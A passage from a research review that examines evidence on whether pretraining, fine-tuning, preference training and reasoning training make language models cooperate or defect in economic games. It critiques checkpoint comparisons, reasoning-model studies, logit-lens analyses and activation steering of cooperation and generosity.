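SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 clearly did not answer at random, but their answers may be no more informative than random ones. SmolLM2 almost always cooperated in these five games, yet its average claim in the Traveler's Dilemma was only 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always picked the first option would do exactly this if the cooperative action and the lowest claim were listed first. As the temptation to take more increased in the common resource game, DeepSeekMath's restraint went from 98% to 83%, 84% and back to 98%, and Llama 3.1 showed a similar dip. It is hard to think of a preference that would produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues do not report swapping the order or names of the actions, a test that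 would have exposed a habit of picking a particular position or label.

Mistral's choices look the most like coin tosses. If its players had contributed independently at random 48% of the time, the standard deviation across the five runs of the public goods game would have been about 1.3 points. The actual standard deviation was between 0.9 and 2.1 points, depending on the payoffs. OLMo's runs differed by up to 24 points, as expected if players reacted to each other and different groups settled into different habits. Mistral's choices were not entirely random, though, because it cooperated much more in the assurance game than in the donation game.

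InternLM2's base model cooperated at a similar rate in every game, regardless of the payoffs, but its rate fell by 7.6 points when it was given more rounds of history. Liu and colleagues cite this result and Qwen3's 6-point fall as evidence that some base models respond to history.

OLMo and Qwen3 are the only base models whose choices clearly fit the games' incentives. Both almost never gave in the donation game, where giving always lowers the giver's payoff, and nearly always joined the project in the assurance game, where joining raises a player's payoff if the others join. OLMo's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30% as the cost of volunteering rose from one eighth of the benefit to seven eighths.

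The objection is therefore serious for five of the seven families. The main findings still hold in the other two. OLMo's average cooperation in the five games fell from about 42% to 26% after SFT and stayed there, while Nemotron's went from 47% to 46% and then 39%. In both families, the longer record also reduced cooperation more after post-training than before it. But two families are too few to establish a general effect of post-training.

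Binz and colleagues found that base models predict people's responses better than post-trained ones. This is some indirect evidence against pure noise, since it means base models can use the information in a transcript of an experiment. However, continuing a transcript is closer to what pretraining teaches than giving a rationale followed by an action label is. The Llama 3.1 base model could be good at the first task and still give nearly the same answer every time in the second.

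### Small models and mixed recipes

Liu and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may follow a long record better, or handle the payoffs more sensibly before any post-training, so these effects may not be the same size in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

The training stages also differ from family to family. DeepSeekMath's SFT and reinforcement learning were for mathematics, while Nemotron's SFT covered conversation, reasoning, programming and other subjects. An average over seven families therefore estimates the effect of a mixture of recipes and cannot identify which examples or rewards mattered. SmolLM2's SFT checkpoint also came from a version of the base model adapted to longer texts, but the researchers tested the ordinary published base model. That difference could matter in an experiment about long records, and SmolLM2 had the largest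 change in the memory curse between base and SFT.

### Inferring causes from finished models

Comparing checkpoints within a family still gives much better evidence about training than comparing finished models does. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) compares finished models. It presents 20 cases of AI model behaviour in a format adapted from medical case reports, and calls each model's weights and training its "Core" and its instructions and surroundings its "Shell".

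In the most carefully controlled case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku played a trust game, and its cooperation rate fell from 95% to 20% when Jeong added instructions to compete. An index of how far instructions changed the model's behaviour was 0.75 in this game but only 0.10 in chess. The weights stayed the same, so the experiment shows that the instructions caused the fall, but not why the rate was 95% without them. Jeong gives "cooperative behavior from RLHF helpfulness training" as an example of a tendency in the Core, but the 95% could instead have come from pretraining, SFT or the wording of the game.

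Jeong also attributes differences between finished models to their Cores. In another simulation, a change of persona reduced the survival rate of Mistral agents from 95% to 15% but barely affected Haiku agents. Mistral and Haiku come from different companies and differ in architecture and in every stage of training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. Haiku's sensitivity to instructions also varied between experiments. *M-CARE* describes it as resistant to all influence from instructions in that simulation, but competitive instructions reversed its behaviour in the trust game.

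Seven of the 20 cases are in a category of problems that Jeong blames on RLHF. Five of the seven come from one autonomous agent's reports about itself, which *M-CARE* places at its lowest level of evidence. In one of these five, the agent suggested RLHF as a reason it never asked for clarification. The model's training text may well have included the claim that RLHF causes such behaviour, so its explanation adds little evidence.

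### Taking risks

Cooperation often involves risk. In the assurance game, a player who joins the project gets nothing if too few others join, and post-trained models joined less often than base models. One possible reason is that post-training makes models more cautious in general. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested whether training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it avoid risk.

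They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 60 question-and-answer pairs for each of the three qualities. They trained one version on all three sets combined, about 180 pairs, minus the quarter held back for testing. They then offered each model 10 dollars and asked how much it would invest in an asset with equal chances of doubling the investment or losing it all. They repeated the question 100 times.

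| Training | Average investment |
|---|---|
| None added | $6.98 |
| Harmlessness | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness | $4.98 |
| All three qualities | $1.82 |

The fully trained model also described itself as risk-averse about 98% of the time. It remained more cautious than before the training when choosing between American shares and government bonds. With figures from recessions in the prompt, it put 4% into shares, compared with 43% before the training. Instructions to love risk did not remove the gap.

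Because Ouyang and colleagues chose the training data themselves, their added examples must have caused the change. Comparisons of published checkpoints lack this advantage. However, the experiment does not test the effect of RLHF, because they fine-tuned the model on example answers and used no human-preference reward. They nevertheless suggest that a hidden preference for safety in the reward function might explain the result. The model they started from was also not strictly a base model, since the company OpenPipe had already optimised it. They describe its attitude to risk inconsistently, as mostly risk-neutral in one place and mostly risk-loving in another.

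The amounts are also a doubtful measure of attitude to risk. Someone who invests x dollars ends up with either 10 + x or 10 − x, so the average result is 10 dollars whatever x is. A risk-neutral investor would be indifferent between all amounts, a risk-averse one would invest nothing, and a risk-loving one everything. The model trained on harmlessness invested exactly 5 dollars every time. This could be a habit of naming the middle of the range, which a small amount of repetitive training might easily produce. Training on all three qualities also had a smaller effect at higher stakes, reducing investment by 52% of the money available when the model had 10 dollars but by only 23% when it had 100. A control model fine-tuned on the same number of examples about a neutral subject would help separate the effect of the ethical content from that of fine-tuning in general.

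Preference training can make a model more or less willing to take risks, depending on which answers the developers prefer and what the prompt says about the person the model is playing. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) used DPO to match models' attitudes to risk to their assigned personas. The preferred answer was a statement in favour of risk for personas they had classed as risk-loving, and a cautious statement for risk-averse ones. They report that this brought the models' choices closer to the personas, particularly in complex decisions.

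## Models trained to reason

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Several teams have found that reasoning models cooperate less than ordinary chat models, although both kinds undergo post-training.

The training may have changed the weights in a way that favours selfish choices, or the reasoning a model writes out may change its choice, since the model reads that reasoning before it decides. An experimenter can test the second explanation by asking an ordinary chat model to reason step by step, without new training.

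### Rewards for correct answers

Human annotators may favour generous answers, but checking mathematics answers with a program does not reward generosity. A one-shot social dilemma also resembles a mathematics problem, because the prompt contains numbers and a few lines of arithmetic show that one action has a higher payoff whatever the others do. A model that habitually looks for the correct answer may choose that action, even if nobody has told it to maximise its own payoff.

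Developers can also reward this kind of play directly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on newly generated payoff tables that rewards a model for answers close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such a reward would favor defection over cooperation, because each of two cooperators could gain by defecting. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on economic problems made a 7-billion-parameter model reach equilibria more often in games it had not trained on.

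Neither result shows that training on ordinary mathematics makes a model selfish. The Nemotron checkpoints are more direct evidence on that question. The mathematics and programming stages of Nemotron's training each lowered one-shot cooperation by only a few points.

### Free-riding with a choice of rules

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared chat and reasoning models in a public goods game adapted from an experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and received 20 tokens, which it could keep or contribute to its group's project. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

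Members of the sanctioning group could then use a second allowance of 20 tokens to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave its target 1. The other group had no sanctioning stage. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

Punishment can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish agent. In a group of seven, an agent saves about 15 tokens by contributing nothing, and the others need to spend only 6 tokens in total to cancel that gain. But punishers spend their own tokens, so each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

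| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
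| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Every chat model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. In the original experiment, people contributed 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's figure, but they punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all the models rewarded more often.

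Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify its decisions, so the request for written reasoning cannot explain the gap. The chat models wrote their reasons and still contributed. The remaining explanations are the models' training and the extra reasoning that reasoning models do before they reply. However, all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and none had a chat counterpart that differed from it only in reasoning training. Contributions also rose with the amount of reasoning across the three o3-mini rows, which is the opposite of the overall pattern, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

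To check the results, the researchers raised and lowered the multiplier and the endowment for Llama and o1-mini, and made punishment weaker or more expensive. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment in every version, and o1-mini between 7% and 50%. The contrast between the models therefore held, but o1-mini's play doesn't look like careful calculation. It contributed 20% when the multiplier was 1.2 and only 7% when it was 2.5, although contributing costs less at the higher multiplier.

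Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the instructions as a story about community members investing in a project. Llama's behavior barely changed, while o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of decisions. The researchers conclude that the phrasing matters less than the models' strategic calculations. The drop in o1-mini's free-riding is still large for a change in wording, but it may not be real, because they ran each check only once and o1-mini's results varied a lot between runs of the original game.

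### Giving and greed

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested reasoning prompts and reasoning models separately. They began with GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game for four players. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them, and the researchers doubled the contributions and split them equally. The prompt gave the model no goal. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first had to write 15 steps of reasoning. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop.

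The weights didn't change, so the request for steps must have caused the fall. In another test, Li and Shirado let GPT-4o answer, then told it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut cooperation by 58%, but asking a model to think again may also suggest that its first answer was wrong.

They then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed | Dictator game, share given away |
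|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 49.6% |
| o1 | 16% | 20% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32.1% |

The reasoning model in each pair was less generous in all three games, but the size of the effect varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most informative case because Li and Shirado compared the same model with extended thinking off and on. With it on, the model still cooperated nearly all the time in the two games with a yes-or-no choice. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even without reasoning.

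Some of the high rates may reflect the order of the options, since the cooperative choice was always Option A. In two further games, where Option A meant paying to punish someone, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it every time, so it may have favoured whichever option came first. GPT-4o did not show this pattern, since it chose Option A in only 13% of trials in one of the punishment games.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less, so its cooperation fell partly because of its partners.

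Li and Shirado suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback taught the models to give. They trace the greed to reasoning techniques with roots in programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments test neither idea. The experiments include no base model, so the giving could equally have come from pretraining or SFT, and the comparison of reasoning models does not separate the effects of different kinds of training examples.

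### Recent models and the rules that make them cooperate

Newer models can be selfish even when they answer without reasoning first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time in one-shot play. Gemini did so both with reasoning switched on and when it had to answer directly. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, and it still free-rode in about 80% of public goods decisions.

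Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning from earlier models, including those they don't sell as reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned the conclusion of that reasoning and no longer need to write out the steps. But the prompt also told every agent to maximise its own points. In a one-shot dilemma, an agent that follows this instruction should defect, so the result is better evidence of how obedient and competent the models are than of what they would do without a goal.

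The same models cooperated much more when the researchers changed the rules. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw records of their new partners' past play. With mediation, agents could hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knew in advance. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

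A contract can remove the dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If a contract requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

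| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' own past play shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, earlier partners' play also shown | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population. Repetition worked fairly well, but much of the benefit disappeared when partners changed, even though agents could see how their new partners had behaved. With reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record yet.

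The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, both under these rules and in the one-shot games. Agents that would all defect in a single round could therefore cooperate often in a simulation with contracts or steady partners, even with the same training.

### Which cause each comparison varies

The comparisons differ in whether they change the model, the working that precedes the answer, or both.

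| Comparison | Different training? | Different working? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado: GPT-4o, direct or 15 steps | No | Yes | Contributions fall from 96% to 33% |
| Li and Shirado: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off or on | No | Yes | Contributions fall from 99% to 93% |
| Tewolde and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off or on | No | Yes | Almost complete defection in both |
| Li and Shirado: GPT-4o or o1 | Yes | Yes | Contributions fall from 96% to 20% |
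| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: chat or reasoning models | Yes | Partly; all wrote justifications | Averages of 15.4 and 9.5 tokens |

Writing out reasoning before answering can clearly reduce cooperation in some models. The evidence that reasoning training itself has an effect is weaker, because the reasoning models also wrote out more reasoning and often differed from the chat models in other ways. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to test a model just before and just after it, with both checkpoints answering without written reasoning. When *The Memory Curse* (2026) repeated its tests of longer histories without written reasoning, some patterns of defection remained.

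Even the direction of the effect is unsettled. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared standard and thinking versions of several models in a wider set of games. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found, and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash barely differed.

These results still refute the general claim that post-training produces cooperation. DeepSeek-R1 is post-trained, but it never cooperated in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game, where the prompt gave it no selfish goal. A narrower claim could be true, for example that preference training made the chat models of 2023 and 2024 more generous and that later training undid this. Confirming this would require comparing checkpoints from the same model.

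### Does reasoning only reveal the payoffs?

A defender of the RLHF explanation could reply that reasoning shows a model what it would lose by cooperating, without changing its preferences. Suppose a model values a point for another player at w times a point for itself. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points, and the other three gain 50 each. The model should therefore contribute if 150w is greater than 50, that is, if w is above one third. With w fixed at 0.2, a model might contribute if it answers at once, because contributing sounds decent, but keep its points if it works out the payoffs first.

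*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The study used a harmony game, in which each player scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does. Selfish and generous players should both cooperate, so a model that doesn't has probably misread the payoffs. Recent reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly, while older chat models did not. But the two generations also differ in size, training data and RLHF methods, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, so better reasoning may not be the only cause.

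The justifications that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected also fit the reply. Among the agents that kept cooperation going, 84.5% of the reasons given for contributing mentioned maximising the agent's own payoff. One reason Llama gave was that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. Without rewards or punishments, that is a mistake in a group of seven. An agent that contributes because of this mistake needs no special concern for others, and correcting the calculation would be enough to stop it from contributing.

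The dictator game is harder to explain in this way. The giver loses every point it gives away, so reasoning has no hidden loss to uncover. Yet all four of Li and Shirado's reasoning versions gave away less than their non-reasoning counterparts, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the same weights with and without reasoning. In Claude's case, the reasoning itself must have affected how the model weighed the two players' payoffs or how it interpreted the task. One of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning in the public goods game suggests how this might happen. Its last step was to ensure self-interest, a goal that was not in the prompt.

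## Changing the model directly: steering and fine-tuning

The studies so far compared models that companies had already trained. A researcher can instead alter a model, give it the same context as before, and see whether its choice changes. Steering adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it reads the prompt, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training.

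If altering a model changes its choice, the alteration must have caused the change, but this doesn't explain why the model made its original choice. A researcher who makes a model generous by steering has found something inside it that affects generosity, which pretraining, SFT or RLHF could have put there. Making a model selfish by fine-tuning shows only that this kind of training is enough to produce selfishness. To find where a tendency came from, researchers also have to examine the base model, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did in their study of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

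### Reading the choice at each layer

Language models process a prompt in a series of layers, which *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) describes for Llama 3.1 8B. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers. Each layer adds its results to the numbers it received, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into a probability for each of 128,256 possible next tokens.

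The logit lens is a method of making this conversion early. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took the residual stream at the final token after each layer, applied the conversion that the model normally makes only at the end, and compared the scores for the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". If the scores are C and D, then

P(Cooperate) = e^C / (e^C + e^D).

After the last layer, this is the model's real output, restricted to the two words. After an earlier layer, it shows roughly which word the model would favour if processing stopped there.

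In their game, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. They instructed the agent to maximise its own total payoff. For the lens, they used 50 prompts with a made-up record of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos first applied the lens to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model whose layers they number from 0 to 31. "Defect" was more probable than "Cooperate" up to layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer. They call the late rise a cooperative override because it reverses the earlier lean towards defection, the action that self-interest predicts.

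Two larger models showed a similar late rise but ended higher. The table shows these values alongside the models' play in 50-round games against copies of themselves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured play by its distance from mutual defection, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. Half this distance is roughly the cooperation rate.

| Model | Late peak | Final value | Cooperation when asked only for an action | Cooperation when asked to reason first |
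|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.952 | 0.393 | 2% | About 2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.970 | 0.821 | 100% | About 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.970 | 0.589 | 100% | About 15% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that the final values put the models in the same order as their play with reasoning. This is wrong because they count the 70B model as fully cooperative in those games, when its distance of 0.00 means that it practically always defected. The final values fit play without reasoning better, since the only model with a value below one half is also the only one that defected. With three models, that could easily be a coincidence.

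They also looked for the parts of the 8B model that produce the override. They switched off the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that focused most on the opponent's past moves. This changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they switched off all 32 heads in layer 10. The override therefore doesn't depend on those five heads and may be spread across much of the network.

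### Pushing the choice in either direction

For steering, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a vector v that they had computed as the difference between average activations at layer 22 on contrasting prompts. They scaled it to a length of 1. If h is the residual stream, their two interventions were

steering: h becomes h + αv

clamping: h becomes h + (c − h·v)v.

The product h·v measures how far h extends in the direction of v. Steering adds a fixed amount to it, while clamping sets it to c, whatever it was before, without changing the rest of h. If h·v is 4 and c is 10, clamping adds 6v to h.

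Steering the 8B model at layers 20, 22 and 24 changed the probability of "Cooperate". The probability was 0.393 without steering. It fell to 0.005 at a steering strength of α = −5 and rose to 0.509 at +5, 0.821 at +10 and 0.974 at +15. Stronger steering also damaged the model's writing, which was visibly worse at +10 and broke down into repetition at +20 and −20.

Clamping gave cleaner results. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed only the final token's activation at layer 22 and tried 20 values of c from −30 to 30. Each increase in c raised the probability of "Cooperate", from 0.000 at c = −30 to 0.925 at c = 30, and the model's text stayed fluent.

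This is evidence that a small change inside the model can control the balance between the two words, but weaker evidence that v is a special direction for cooperation. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recomputed the vector from three new sets of prompts, the new vectors closely matched each other but were almost at right angles to v. They also tried three random directions.

| Direction | P(Cooperate) at c = −30 | P(Cooperate) at c = 30 |
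|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Recomputed, first set | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| Recomputed, second set | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| Recomputed, third set | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random, first | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random, second | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random, third | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original direction is privileged because clamping the recomputed directions had much less effect. But clamping two of the three random directions moved the probability almost as far as clamping the original. Those two moved it the opposite way, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary, and flipping the third random direction would make it raise cooperation from 0.038 to 0.858. The paper reports only the end points for the random directions, so the changes in between may be less smooth than with v.

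The vector's effects in other games also make it hard to interpret as a preference for cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate by choosing Stag get 4 points each, while a player who chooses Hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Steering that favoured "Cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma pushed the model towards Hare. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, steering had no reliable effect.

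Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not steer the model during games. All their figures come from comparing the scores of two words at the end of a prompt that asked the model to think step by step before answering. The model was not about to name an action at that point. Without clamping, it continued with "Please respond with your answer", and when clamped hard towards cooperation, it continued with "Please make a decision". They acknowledge that this limits their causal claims. Whether clamping would change what an agent does over 50 rounds remains untested.

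### The override in the base model

If post-training had created the override, the base model should lack it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to the base version of Llama-3-8B. The probability of "Cooperate" was above 0.60 at layer 13, reached about 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and never fell back. The base model therefore ended on "Cooperate", while the post-trained version ended on "Defect".

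For this model and this prompt, post-training therefore lowered the probability of cooperation, the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe this as restraining a tendency that was already there. They suggest that the model absorbed the tendency from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they present this as an interpretation rather than a finding.

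The result agrees with Liu and colleagues' games, in which the Llama 3.1 base model mostly cooperated. That cooperation may have come from a bias toward a particular position or label, and the same may be true here, because the published prompt lists "Cooperate" before "Defect". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not test the base model with the order reversed or have it play any games.

The measurement also comes from an earlier version of the study, whose randomly generated prompts nobody can reproduce exactly. In that version, the post-trained model peaked at about 0.80, compared with 0.952 on the newer prompts, so the base model's 0.99 could also change. The two models' final values differ enough that the contrast between them would probably remain.

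The format may matter more. Developers train an instruct model to answer inside a chat template, a fixed layout that separates the user's words from the model's. All the internal tests used plain text without this template, which is normal for a base model but unusual for its instruct version. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from how well each handles plain text.

### What happens without the word "Cooperate"

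Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also kept the models the same and changed the prompt. The original prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and stated that mutual defection was its equilibrium. They removed these clues one by one, rescaled the payoffs without changing the best choice, and finally renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square". All the models were post-trained and had to answer with a single word.

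| Version of the prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models nearly always cooperated in every version that contained the word "Cooperate". With neutral labels, they cooperated at around chance. The payoffs and weights had not changed, so their steady cooperation depended on the labels.

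The internal signature also depended on the action labels. In the 8B model, the late rise appeared in all four versions with the original labels and disappeared when the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square". It was also absent from six other games with random payoffs and neutral labels, where the shape of the curve depended on which label came first in the prompt.

But the 8B model cooperated 72% of the time with neutral labels, so it doesn't need the override to cooperate. The final lens value was a poor guide to how this model played. In all versions with the original labels, it stayed between 0.359 and 0.393, while actual cooperation ranged from 2% to 100%. The lens prompts always showed a history of defection, whereas agents in the games produced their own histories, which may explain some of the mismatch.

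The larger models' cooperation also depended on their partners. They cooperated in every round with each other, but when one of them played the 8B model in the named game, both soon defected almost all the time. A record of defection was enough to override the word "Cooperate", which was still in the prompt.

Removing the word did not make the models play well. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. But across all 48, play came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of games for Qwen 72B, 17% for Qwen 32B, 8% for Llama 8B and none for Llama 70B. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a word-triggered circuit, rather than a lack of competence, keeps the models from playing the equilibrium.

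The base model's result suggests that cooperation comes from pretraining, while the label tests suggest that it comes from the prompt's wording. These could both be true if pretraining taught the models an association with the word "Cooperate" that affects them only when the word is in the prompt. An agent would then cooperate because of its training and its context together. Confirming this would require testing the base model with neutral labels, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not do. If it still favoured the cooperative action, pretraining would have taught it something more general than a response to a word.

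### Steering generosity

Several other teams have steered models in the dictator game, with vectors that they obtained by comparing a model's activations under different prompts.

Ma built vectors for features of the prompt, such as the change from a male to a female persona or from one framing of the game to another. These vectors can overlap, for instance if the model associates women with generosity. Ma therefore removed the overlap. For vectors a and b, the part of a that has nothing in common with b is

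a − (a·b / b·b) b.

Adding the cleaned vectors to the residual stream could substantially change the relationship between a feature such as gender and the model's decision. Prompt features thus affect choices through activations that an experimenter can adjust without changing the prompt. Ma notes that this concerns how the model represents social ideas, and that comparisons with people need separate evidence.

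Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for generosity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using pairs of prompts that differed in one word, which described the decision-maker as either generous or selfish. The model gave away 49.1% of the money as a generous person and 22.1% as a selfish one. With no persona, it gave 46.4%, so its default was close to its generous behaviour.

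They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that often have a recognisable meaning. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the two personas, about 0.02% of all features. With the generous prompt in place, they replaced the values of some of these features with their values under the selfish prompt. Replacing features that were relatively active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing features associated with quick judgements cut it by only 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features cut it by 0.6.

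Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a steering vector and applied it to a prompt with no persona. The vector worked in games they had not used to build it. As the investor in a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. The same vector barely affected the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not just make the model name larger numbers. This transfer is better evidence of a general tendency than any result from the dictator game alone, because the games differ in their rules and in which action counts as generous.

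*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) found that, in a different model, Qwen 2.5-7B, steering towards generosity works better than steering away from it. Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, with and without instructions to put others first. Without steering, the model gave away $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. With moderate steering towards altruism, it gave as much as $55. Moderate steering away from altruism made it slightly more selfish, but stronger steering in that direction made it give more again.

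Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that their override explains the asymmetry, since a researcher can amplify an active process but can only suppress it so far. But their own results don't show the same pattern. Steering of −5 lowered the probability of cooperation by 39 points, while +5 raised it by only 12.

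Steering can also change what a model says more than what it does. Sun and Zhang had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate how altruistic each answer was. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, strong steering tripled the ratings but raised the payment by only 50%. They also built a forgiveness vector and tested it in a trust game with a partner who had previously kept everything. The model's answers became more forgiving in tone, but it sent less money because it recommended small amounts as a careful way to rebuild trust. Researchers who judge a simulation by the agents' explanations could therefore mistake warmer language for more cooperation.

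Another of their vectors targeted the model's predictions about others. Steering with it changed the predicted generosity of other players more than steering with the ordinary altruism vector did. The distinction matters in the public goods game, where an agent may contribute out of altruism or because it predicts that the others will contribute too. The two vectors overlap, so Sun and Zhang describe the representations as only partially distinct.

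None of these three studies compares a base model with its post-trained version, and their vectors come from contrasts that the researchers wrote into prompts. The studies show that a persona in the prompt and a vector in the residual stream can have similar effects on a choice, but not which stage of training made the model respond that way.

### Training a chosen preference

Fine-tuning can test whether training can create an economic preference. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-4o, which cooperated too much and responded too little to changes in the payoffs in their three games: a trust game, an ultimatum game and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player sees the other's move before choosing. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that the reasoning model o3-mini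 came closer to maximising its payoff.

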